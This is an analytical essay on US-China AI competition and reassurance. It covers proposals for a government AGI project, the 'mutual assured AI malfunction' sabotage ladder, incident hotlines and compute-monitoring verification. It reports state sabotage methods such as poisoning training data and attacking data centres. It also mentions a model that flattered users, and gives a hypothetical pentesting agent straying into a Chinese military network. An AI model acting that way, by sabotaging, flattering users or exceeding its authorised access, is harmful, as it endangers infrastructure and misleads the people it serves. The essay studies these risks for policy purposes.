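At the end of 2026, AI development is still civilian-led in both the United States and China. Companies raise most of the money, hire most of the researchers and sell mainly to civilians. But the armed forces' use of AI is no longer civilian-led. In the United States, this changed between the July 2025 contracts and the September 2026 court ruling. The change is harder to date in China, because military-civil fusion never firmly separated the two sectors.

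The railways of about 1900 are the closest earlier parallel to AI. But neither Washington nor Beijing can count the models that the other country's companies have finished and not released, the way Germany could count the lines Russia was building.

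## Arguments over who should lead the development of advanced AI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. Two years later companies still do most of the work on advanced AI, and specialists still disagree about whether they should. Some want a public programme like Apollo, and others want the national security agencies in charge. A third group thinks the choice of leader matters less than keeping military and civilian AI recognizably different.

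### Apollo instead of Manhattan

Chessen and Martell (2025) respond directly to the Commission in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*. Neither is hostile to military AI. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat who works at RAND, a research organization, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer.

They point out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4 per cent of American national income a year, or roughly $100 billion a year today. The Manhattan Project was a secret military programme with a single product, while Apollo was public and civilian and trained people far beyond NASA. One of Apollo's scholarships helped Martell's mother earn a mathematics degree in 1962.

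Much of their argument is about the United States itself. They expect AGI to have thousands of uses, so the country that uses it most widely will gain the most. They also argue that people will not use a technology they distrust, and cite nuclear power as a warning. By their count, it caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, but its association with the bomb helped turn the public against it. An Apollo-style programme would pay for research that companies neglect, help small businesses adopt AI, build power stations and protect the best models from theft.

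Supporters of civilian leadership also expect it to be safer internationally. A secret military project could start the race that Washington wants to avoid, while a peaceful scientific one would give China less reason for alarm. The United States might also lose such a race, because the outcome would depend on how fast each country could build. China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States.

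The domestic argument is better supported than the other, and it fits what Ding and Dafoe found about electricity. Chessen and Martell offer little evidence that a rival would believe the peaceful label. NASA's civilian status did not stop Soviet analysts from suspecting that the Space Shuttle had a military purpose, and the proposed programme would have defence goals and closely guarded models.

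The two proposals are also more alike than their names suggest. Michael Kuiken, a member of the Commission, said in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the government would work through contracts with AI companies, as it had with industry for both Apollo and the atomic bomb. The same companies could do much the same work under either plan, though how much they published and who set their goals would differ.

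### Do companies keep a race visible?

A simpler case for civilian leadership requires no new programme and rests on Vaynman and Volpe's assumption that commercial breakthroughs will stay visible. One of their examples, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, is Anthropic's announcement in November 2024 that it had put a Claude model on a top-secret network so that officials could test it for nuclear risks, whereas a weapons laboratory would probably not have publicised such a test.

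Sarah Kreps takes the opposite view in the same collection. She argues that AI progress lies in datasets, private code and private computing, so a rival has nothing like a missile to count. Companies also follow their own timetables, and a corporate misstep could start an escalation that no government chose. Events since then favour Kreps, because the leading American companies now hold models much stronger than those they sell. A busy commercial sector doesn't prove peaceful intent either, since Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, also made real medicines.

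Commercial competition also brings dangers. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, notes that in 2025 the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the companies to relax their safeguards if a competitor did. Companies had sometimes held back a finished model for months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks.

Brundage accepts that better procedures explain part of the change. But better procedures should also have let fewer known faults reach the public, and OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. This is a reasonable inference from a few examples. It means China has to worry about an American company's accidents as well as the American government's intentions.

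### The case for a government project

The Commission put its proposed AGI project first among 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give the work its highest priority for supplies. Kuiken told Axios that the United States should expect China to surprise it and not rely on intelligence agencies for a warning. But if American agencies cannot track Chinese AI reliably, Chinese agencies may be no better at tracking an American project, and they would have the same reason to assume the worst.

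Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, made a fuller case in *IV. The Project*, part of the series *Situational Awareness* (2024). The essay predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will take charge of the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and argues that it should. This need not mean nationalization. The leading laboratories, cloud companies and government might form a joint venture, with a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing. The Senate might confirm its leaders.

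A lead over China would be lost if China could steal the finished model. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company can keep out a determined foreign intelligence service without government vetting, secure buildings and guards. Brundage, who wants international standards instead of a national race, also thinks the companies are vulnerable. He cites RAND researchers who thought the companies were years away from being able to stop the most capable state hackers. But government control doesn't guarantee security either. The Manhattan Project had guards and vetting, and Klaus Fuchs still passed its bomb design to the Soviet Union.

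Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence to a nuclear arsenal and asks why a company's chief executive should control it. Elon Musk's refusal to extend Starlink to Crimea during the war in Ukraine shows that a chief executive can already make decisions with military consequences. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) argues that a government project could be just as dangerous at home. If superintelligence can defeat any foreign army, the few officials who control it can also ignore Congress and the courts. A secret emergency programme would give outsiders little chance to object before it was finished.

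**Bargaining.** In another essay in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a two-year lead, unlike a two-month lead, would give the United States time to slow down for safety. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he says, it could offer to share the peaceful benefits of AI and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in exchange for limits on China's own AI. He thinks an earlier treaty would collapse, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly racing ahead for a few months.

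The United States made a similar offer, the Baruch Plan, in 1946, when it alone had the bomb, but Stalin went on to build his own. Aschenbrenner also admits that the incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous" and that the country that was behind would want to disable the leading country's computers before it was too late. The offer to China would therefore come after the most dangerous period.

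Other critics doubt that such a project is needed. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* describes AI as an ingredient in thousands of products, so governments could protect their military uses without controlling the whole industry, as they do with most other technologies. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that treating AI as a contest for national survival makes that contest more likely. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of the forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. For instance, the US government loosened some export controls, whereas Aschenbrenner's argument implied tightening them. The predicted date for the government project has not yet arrived.

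### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) raise a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy*, that China would not let such a project finish. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They picture a compound in the American desert, full of chips and easy to see from orbit, where many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals.

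China would have two outcomes to fear. If the Americans lost control of their superintelligence, everyone would be in danger. If they kept control, China would be at their mercy. Waiting looks bad in both cases, so China would try to stop the project, and the United States would do the same to a Chinese one. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The response would escalate roughly as follows:

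1. A government spies on its rival's AI projects, for example by breaking into researchers' phones and office messages.
2. If it sees a bid for dominance, it secretly damages the work. Hackers or insiders corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often.
3. If that is not enough, it openly attacks the data centre's cooling or power supply with cyber weapons.
4. It bombs the data centre or the power station that supplies it. The paper considers this step probably unnecessary.
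5. As a last resort, it threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Each government can foresee these steps, so neither should try for a monopoly. Putting data centres underground would not help much, because they could take three to five times as long to build and spies and hackers could still reach them.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect this standoff to stay stable without deliberate effort. They want governments to make the steps clear to each other in advance, build data centres away from cities and prevent chip smuggling. Governments would also need a way to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. The standoff is meant to allow time for better verification, not to last for decades.

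Private ownership would not necessarily protect a project from sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues say that corporations are already paying for several "AI Manhattan Projects". A government that fears superintelligence has much the same reason to sabotage a company's data centre as it has to sabotage an army's, unless it believes that the company is far from success or would refuse to share the result with its own government.

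### Why the threat might fail

Mazarr repeats several objections that he and two RAND colleagues raised earlier. Neither country could destroy the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might also escape the threat, which gives both countries a reason to hurry.

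Mazarr's most serious objection is to the nuclear comparison. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could still retaliate after being hit, so neither gained by attacking first, but MAIM depends on a readiness to attack first. Mazarr and his colleagues predicted a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", which would resemble July 1914 more than the later Cold War, with each government studying the other's progress in near paranoia.

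The point about hundreds of targets is weaker, because Hendrycks and colleagues prefer sabotage to bombing and a few projects do most of the leading work. They recommend sabotage partly because training runs often go wrong on their own, so the victim may never notice an attack. But a government cannot be deterred by attacks it does not notice, and it may blame a rival for an ordinary fault. Sabotage may also only delay a project. Stuxnet, their own example, did not stop Iran from enriching uranium.

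AI Frontiers starts from the same fears and recommends an agreement. It describes a "trust dilemma", in which both countries would rather hold back, but each races only because it thinks the other is racing. It adds that the worse a race would be, the more willing the countries should be to accept imperfect verification.

That is true only if both governments fear losing control of the technology. A government that expects to control superintelligence sees an enormous gain from cheating, and in Coe and Vaynman's model a larger gain means its rival has to watch it more closely.

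### An "AI cartel"

Vaynman and Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, aim to keep AI-equipped weapons recognizable, having given up on controlling AI itself. They propose that the leading states and companies enforce that aim together. One country could not do it alone, since American chip controls did not stop DeepSeek. They think an arrangement between Washington and Beijing would also be too narrow, because it would leave out other governments and several companies that matter.

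Members would have to use watermarks, special hardware and separate networks, and make their military AI record its reasoning in a form that people could follow. Auditors would check that all these features worked. To buy military AI from a member, a country would have to accept the same rules, much as buyers of nuclear technology have to accept safeguards.

Armed forces may want isolated networks and traceable decisions for their own reasons, just as they built missile silos to protect their missiles, not to help monitors.

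Companies would need reasons to join, and Vaynman and Volpe find three in other industries:

- **Higher prices.** Wood with a Forest Stewardship Council certificate sells for more, and some large retailers will not stock anything else.
- **Fear of exclusion.** American chemical companies stood to lose up to $600 million a year if their country stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.
- **Help from governments.** Diamond traders in the Kimberley Process, which keeps out stones that finance wars, rely on customs officers in 86 countries.

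The second motive is probably the strongest for AI companies, because governments are large customers. But it can also work against the cartel. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to exclude Anthropic to try to make it accept wider military use of a commercial model, which mixed the two sectors further.

Vaynman and Volpe say the cartel could work only if a cheater gained little and could not keep a lead secret for long. They say it would fail if the first country to reach AGI could disarm the others, or if the rules forced companies to reveal valuable secrets.

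A more basic weakness of the markers is that a watermark can identify a military system, but its absence does not show that a system is civilian. To find unmarked military systems, inspectors would have to search ordinary data centres, which is the kind of access that governments refuse. Armed forces would also have to stop using commercial models such as Claude and DeepSeek. The cartel therefore looks more useful for missiles, drones and ships, which monitors can at least find, than for software that picks targets or plans supplies.

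### A long fog or a fast race

Kreps and Brundage disagree about which period is dangerous, partly because they expect advanced AI to arrive at different times. In 2025 Kreps thought full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. That would leave governments guessing about each other for decades, as Washington and Moscow did from 1945 to 1962, through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people, which would give governments far too little time to prepare.

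Kreps wants faster progress only if rivals can track it through published tests, signs of computing use and disclosures about new models. Kreps also hopes that AGI will help leaders predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. Governments could build their own simulations in a common format and compare the results. This seems optimistic, because a government that distrusts its rival will probably distrust the rival's forecasts too. Kreps concedes that China might prefer secrecy and that shared models could repeat the same mistakes.

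Brundage fears a "flash war" (named after the 2010 stock market "flash crash"), in which automated systems on each side would react to each other faster than anyone could intervene. He also fears a deliberate attack by a government that believes its rival is about to neutralize its nuclear weapons. The Cold War superpowers had years to develop arms control and habits of restraint, but the balance in AI could change within weeks.

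Kreps's advice and Brundage's conflict less than they first appear to. Kreps would accept fast development if it came with openness, and Brundage wants common safety standards and outside checks, which would also give rivals more information. At the end of 2026, AI is advancing quickly while companies keep their strongest models to themselves, a combination that neither Kreps nor Brundage recommends.

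### Calming a frightened rival

Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, assumes that one country will fall behind and asks how the leading country can keep the other from attacking. The leading country can protect its AI industry, threaten to retaliate or offer reassurance.

Protection requires spare capacity, stronger defences and fewer single points of failure. It is expensive, and an attacker can still target whatever remains exposed. Threatening retaliation is cheaper, and nuclear weapons probably deter a large strike already, but a small attack that nobody can trace is much harder to deter. Threatening to retaliate against the attacker's AI industry may not work either, since a country that is losing the race might be willing to sacrifice its own weaker industry to damage the leader's.

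Reassurance could include joint research, greater openness or deliberately leaving some AI facilities vulnerable to attack. This last idea contradicts the first approach, and the facilities' private owners would have to agree to it. Mueller also warns that reputations change slowly, so a few friendly gestures will not persuade Beijing that American intentions are good.

He therefore favours steps that do not frighten anyone, such as spare capacity and better ways of tracing an attack. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. Companies make this difficult, because dramatic claims attract investors and the government is heard much less than they are. Commercial leadership can frighten a rival even when the armed forces have done nothing new.

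The Chinese government may not be that frightened. Mueller thinks it might let the United States reach AGI first, then steal what it can and try to put the technology to better use. Mazarr agrees that neither government seems to expect a sudden defeat. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others, so no country would gain complete power at a single moment.

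Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", begins with countries formally promising not to attack each other's AI. Each country would also gather as much intelligence as it could, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society for attacks and accidents. Mazarr emphasizes preparation most because he expects the most common dangers to come from criminals, terrorists and faulty systems.

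The plan is less provocative than MAIM, but part of it would add to the uncertainty that Kreps fears. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry so that no single attack could destroy it. Hidden facilities would also make it harder for a rival to judge the country's progress. Spare capacity at known sites would avoid this problem.

### Where the facts are in dispute

Much of this argument comes down to a few predictions about the technology.

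| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Would a short lead bring decisive military power? | Both racing and sabotage become tempting | There is little reason for either |
| Will superintelligence arrive suddenly? | Governments need limits in place beforehand | They can adjust as they go, as Mazarr expects |
| Can rivals see how far a project has got? | Openness can reassure, and threats can be precise | Each side has to guess, as Kreps fears |
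| Can companies keep out foreign spies? | The case for a government project is weaker | Aschenbrenner's case is stronger |
| Can outsiders find unmarked military AI? | A cartel could work | Its markers prove little |

The first question, whether advanced AI could let one country disarm a nuclear rival, matters most. *Situational Awareness* argues that it could, with sensors that find every submarine and tiny drones that sabotage missiles before launch. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in Kreps and colleagues, disagrees. He argues that a threatened country could cut its nuclear command system off from other networks, or choose its plans by tossing a coin so that no intelligence could predict them. If missile defences became perfect, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. The attack, he adds, would be a vast operation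 that had to work the first time, without a realistic rehearsal.

Pruet and colleagues give an example that tests Fearon's confidence. If AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century of progress at the earlier pace by 2040, before the last of twelve new American missile submarines had made its first patrol. The example is not a forecast, and a country could still rely on its other weapons. Fearon has the better argument for now, because the defender needs only a few of its warheads to survive. But a threatened government may not find this argument convincing, so Mueller's warning about fear still applies.

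None of the senior security officials and experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed was confident they could predict what AI would do. The paper asks AI companies to supply the missing technical evidence, as nuclear scientists did for the first theorists of deterrence. Those scientists worked for governments, whereas much of the evidence about AI belongs to companies that compete with one another and have commercial reasons to keep it secret.

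## What the United States and China can do to reassure each other

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not define human control or offer a way to verify it. The statement also covered only the final decision. Either country could honour it while AI sorted the radar data, judged whether an attack had begun and recommended a response, leaving its president a few minutes to approve or reject it.

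The two governments started again under President Trump. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that he and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI. The two leaders went further when Xi visited Washington in September.

### What each government promised

The American version is more specific than the Chinese one. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The two countries also agreed on a communication channel for "SI incidents". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes a passage in which Beijing said the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and jointly prevent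 its misuse, and that AI must stay under human control.

Neither government promised to limit anything. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The White House did not say what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained what each side would have to tell the other.

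Economic officials have handled the talks so far. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the channel to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. China's commerce ministry described that round as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). But in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

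The two countries' armed forces have separate contacts. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the September agreement also included faster work on military crisis communications. American and Chinese defence officials had formed a working group on this in 2020. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese colonel, thought its first meeting was unusual because the two sides discussed "crisis" and not just "accidents" (Zhou, in *US and China should learn from the Cold War*).

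### What happened in November

According to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

The leaders met on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's official account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. In it, Xi calls for more coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but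 there is no mention of military decisions. In the Chinese-language version, Trump names super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as a field for closer cooperation.

The two leaders discussed AI before the deadline, but it is unclear whether the dialogue itself took place. Neither Bessent's remarks after the meeting nor the Chinese account mentions a separate session, an exchange of testing methods or a working incident channel.

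The human-involvement pledge is weak even as Bessent describes it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. A person who approves hundreds of recommendations could satisfy it, because that person is involved in each one. The pledge would probably not have changed anything in the Iran war, where humans reportedly had the final say over strikes.

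The same week, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect those curbs to test the détente.

### Reassurance without limits

Lonergan argues that the channel and the dialogue are confidence-building measures, not arms control. They would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance between the two countries, and nobody could enforce them, but they might still make accidental escalation less likely.

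Measures short of a treaty are a lower but realistic standard. Lawfare attributes their return to the difficulty of agreeing on treaties or keeping them, and adds that in the United States they do not need approval from Congress. The Center for American Progress argues that the AI dialogue requires mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. The Incidents at Sea agreement supports this, since American and Soviet captains wanted to avoid collisions whatever they thought of each other.

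Lonergan argues that American and Soviet experience in the Cold War offers some guidance on what AI measures could achieve, but that the politics and the technology now differ enough to create new problems and new opportunities. One difference is who owns the dangerous equipment. The 1963 hotline connected leaders whose governments owned all the missiles, and the naval agreement connected the navies that owned the ships. But an AI incident may begin on a company's servers, with a product that neither government controls.

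The two governments may also disagree about what they are trying to prevent. Lonergan notes that China sees AI as a risk to the ruling party as well as to international security. Beijing could therefore regard a chatbot that spreads banned political material as an incident, while Washington would call it free speech. Russia's broad idea of "information security" caused the same problem in the talks on cyber weapons. The two governments could avoid most of this argument by agreeing on a short list of technical events, such as an AI agent entering a military network without permission.

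### Who has to be on the line

AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese security experts that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation, leaving Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. The experts' unofficial dialogue helps inform official talks, and in September they urged both governments to prepare for such cases.

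Other unofficial talks cover similar topics. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from the Beijing institute Tsinghua CISS, describes expert discussions of loss of control, AI-enabled hacking, biological risks and the meaning of basic terms. The institute suggests starting with misuse by people who work for neither government, with measures such as confidence-building on AI-enabled cyber incidents. This is a sensible place to begin because neither side has to admit wrongdoing.

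In a hypothetical case, an American company sells an AI agent that tests networks for weak points, and a shipping firm uses it. During a confrontation over Taiwan, the agent finds a reused password, enters the computers of a Chinese port and moves from there into a system that the Chinese navy uses to schedule fuel. Chinese defenders see an intruder that works faster than any human team and comes from an American company's servers. The intrusion might be a mistake, an operation by a company working for US Cyber Command, or an operation by Cyber Command itself through an ordinary customer account. The company's engineers can see the agent's logs and stop it, but they do not know what the Chinese system is for.

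If the contact point is civilian, the company calls a duty officer at the Treasury or the Commerce Department. The officer tells a Chinese counterpart which servers the agent used, how it got in and the minute at which the company will shut it down. This message is valuable because the Chinese can test it. If the traffic stops at the stated minute, the company does control the agent. The company will call quickly if it deals with this office every week and does not expect punishment for reporting.

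However, a Treasury official cannot promise that Cyber Command is not involved, and may not be told if it is. Similarly, the German chancellor in 1914 did not know about his army's plan to seize Liège. China's commerce ministry must find someone in the armed forces who will listen, which could use up the time the call was meant to save.

If the contact point is military, the company calls the Pentagon, which asks Cyber Command whether the operation is its own. An American officer then tells a Chinese officer that it is not, and perhaps that American forces in the area will hold their positions. The message reaches people who can delay a retaliation. But the Chinese would expect the Pentagon to deny even a real attack, and the Pentagon may be slow to hand over logs that reveal how it watches networks. A company in a legal fight with the Pentagon, as Anthropic was in 2026, might also delay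 its call to consult lawyers.

Calls on the phone line between the two armed forces may go unanswered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. Beijing said the balloon was a civilian airship that had blown off course, and Washington said it was spying. The phone line did not help them settle what the balloon was for.

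The governments need both the civilian route, which carries better evidence, and the military route, which carries more authority, and they need to connect the two before a crisis. A civilian desk in each capital could take the company's report and pass it at once to its own armed forces and to the other country's civilian desk. The military line would then carry only information about what each side's forces are doing, which the civilian line cannot provide. The September agreement includes both routes, but the governments have not said how the two would be connected.

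Practice in communicating matters as much as the equipment. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis simulation he helped to organize, in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A hotline would have delivered the message faster but would not have prevented the misreading. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking first.

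They also need to send the right people to talks. At the AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent mainly technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. Company engineers did not represent either side, although in the case above only they can stop the agent.

Bessent wants each side to warn the other about incidents involving "its" models, but anyone can download a model such as DeepSeek's and run it privately. The developer then has no logs and can't shut down an agent running on the model, so contact desks don't help, however they are arranged.

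### Warning of a large training run

An incident channel begins to work only after something has gone wrong. Monitoring the computing that trains the most capable models could give earlier notice. Daley, whose account of the 1963 test-ban dispute is meant as advice for AI negotiators, sets out a deliberately demanding reference case:

1. The United States and China agree on an amount of computation. Neither may allow a training run above it on covered chips unless the run is declared in advance and monitored.
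2. Each country's laws oblige AI laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters to keep records that they cannot secretly alter.
3. A technical body that both governments run compares these records with lists of chips and with other evidence.
4. If something does not fit, the body asks for managed access to the site, as chemical weapons inspectors do.
5. The governments settle beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what happens next.

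The agreement would give each country warning of the other's progress without limiting what either may build. Daley thinks it is plausible only if both governments value that warning and neither expects a short lead to become permanent. A country that expects to win outright has no reason to announce its progress. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins," quoted by Lonergan, suggests that the US government may not meet the second condition.

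### What a data centre shows

A rival can find the site of a large training run but cannot see what the chips are doing. The amount of computation in a run is roughly

chips × operations per chip per second × share of capacity used × seconds

As an illustration, 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40 per cent of capacity. Satellite images can help estimate the number of chips from the site's size and power supply, but the building would look much the same if the chips had spent those 90 days answering customers' questions.

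Even if the records are honest, a limit on training computation can miss capable models. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, a government could divide this run among four sites and keep each site just below it. Better training methods could also produce the same model with a third of the computation. Daley points out that some models gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without any new training run. The limit would therefore need regular revision, which the two governments would have to negotiate each time.

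With suitable hardware and cryptography, each country could verify how much computation the other's chips had done, and perhaps that they had not been used in a forbidden training run, without seeing the model or its data. This would help distinguish training from running a finished model for users, but not civilian from military purposes, because a single training run can serve both.

The check also works only on chips that both sides know about and trust. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few American H200 chips while it tried to build its own. The more China succeeds, the more any scheme will depend on each country trusting the other's hardware.

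### Three warnings about checking

Daley's reading of arms control history suggests that better technology will not settle the matter by itself.

Checking compliance reveals secrets. A monitor may want to know how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are running to learn whether a run stayed under the limit. Those facts also show how fast a country could mobilize its computing, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off for military secrets, but here a company's most valuable industrial process is at risk too.

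Better analysis also makes spying easier. A series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially once an AI system combines the reports with data on electricity use, hiring and equipment shipments. The inspected country has to worry about what future systems will extract from data it hands over today.

Opponents of an agreement can always describe one more way to cheat, so how much checking is enough is a political decision, as it was with the number of test-ban inspections.

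These problems make each other worse. Fear of spying leads a country to share less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Critics in the other country use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which revives the fear of spying. Daley therefore wants monitoring equipment that separates whether a country complied from all other information, and that lets the inspected country see what information left the building. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that the method would work against a determined state.

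Daley also wants experts to jointly test ways an agreement could be evaded before governments take fixed positions. Seismologists spent two decades doing this for the nuclear test ban. For AI, the tests would need to run in short cycles, perhaps as unofficial exercises at first, and the existing expert talks could host them. Monitoring would also need to be fast, because detecting a forbidden training run after the model has been trained and copied gives no warning.

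### Why not copy the nuclear treaty?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that nuclear non-proliferation is the wrong framework for AI because AI has far more commercial uses than nuclear technology. They say a system built to stop AI's spread would fall short of its goal and distract from practical rules for particular sectors.

Their argument is strong against an agency that tried to decide which countries may have advanced AI, but weaker against Daley's proposal, which covers only a few very large training runs. Daley also rejects nuclear strategy as a model because parity and mutual vulnerability may have no equivalent in AI. He borrows only the method of asking what each check would reveal.

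### Where civilian leadership helps

Companies' leading role makes some of these measures easier to arrange and others harder.

| Measure | Effect of civilian leadership | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about accidents | Easier | Companies hold the logs and can stop the system |
| Shared testing methods | Easier | Companies already test models before release, though rivals may guard the best tests |
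| Records of computing use | Easier, in part | Cloud companies meter their customers for billing |
| Inspections of training sites | Harder | Trade secrets and military work may share a building |
| Assurances about military intentions | Harder | A company cannot speak for the armed forces |
| Limits on military use | Harder | The same model serves offices and armies |

The easier measures mostly deal with accidents and misunderstandings, while the harder ones deal with what a government intends to do. Germany's fear of Russia's railways was also about Russia's intentions.

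This may be why some specialists look for agreements where companies matter least. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, suggests that the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons may offer more room for cooperation than other parts of either field. Perry World House has started a project to find measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept. Governments own the nuclear command systems and have no customers to consult. The two governments could build on the 2024 statement by saying which steps before a launch decision they will also keep under human control, or by promising not to send AI agents into each other's command networks. Rivals could not verify either promise from outside, but each government has a strong interest of its own in keeping it.
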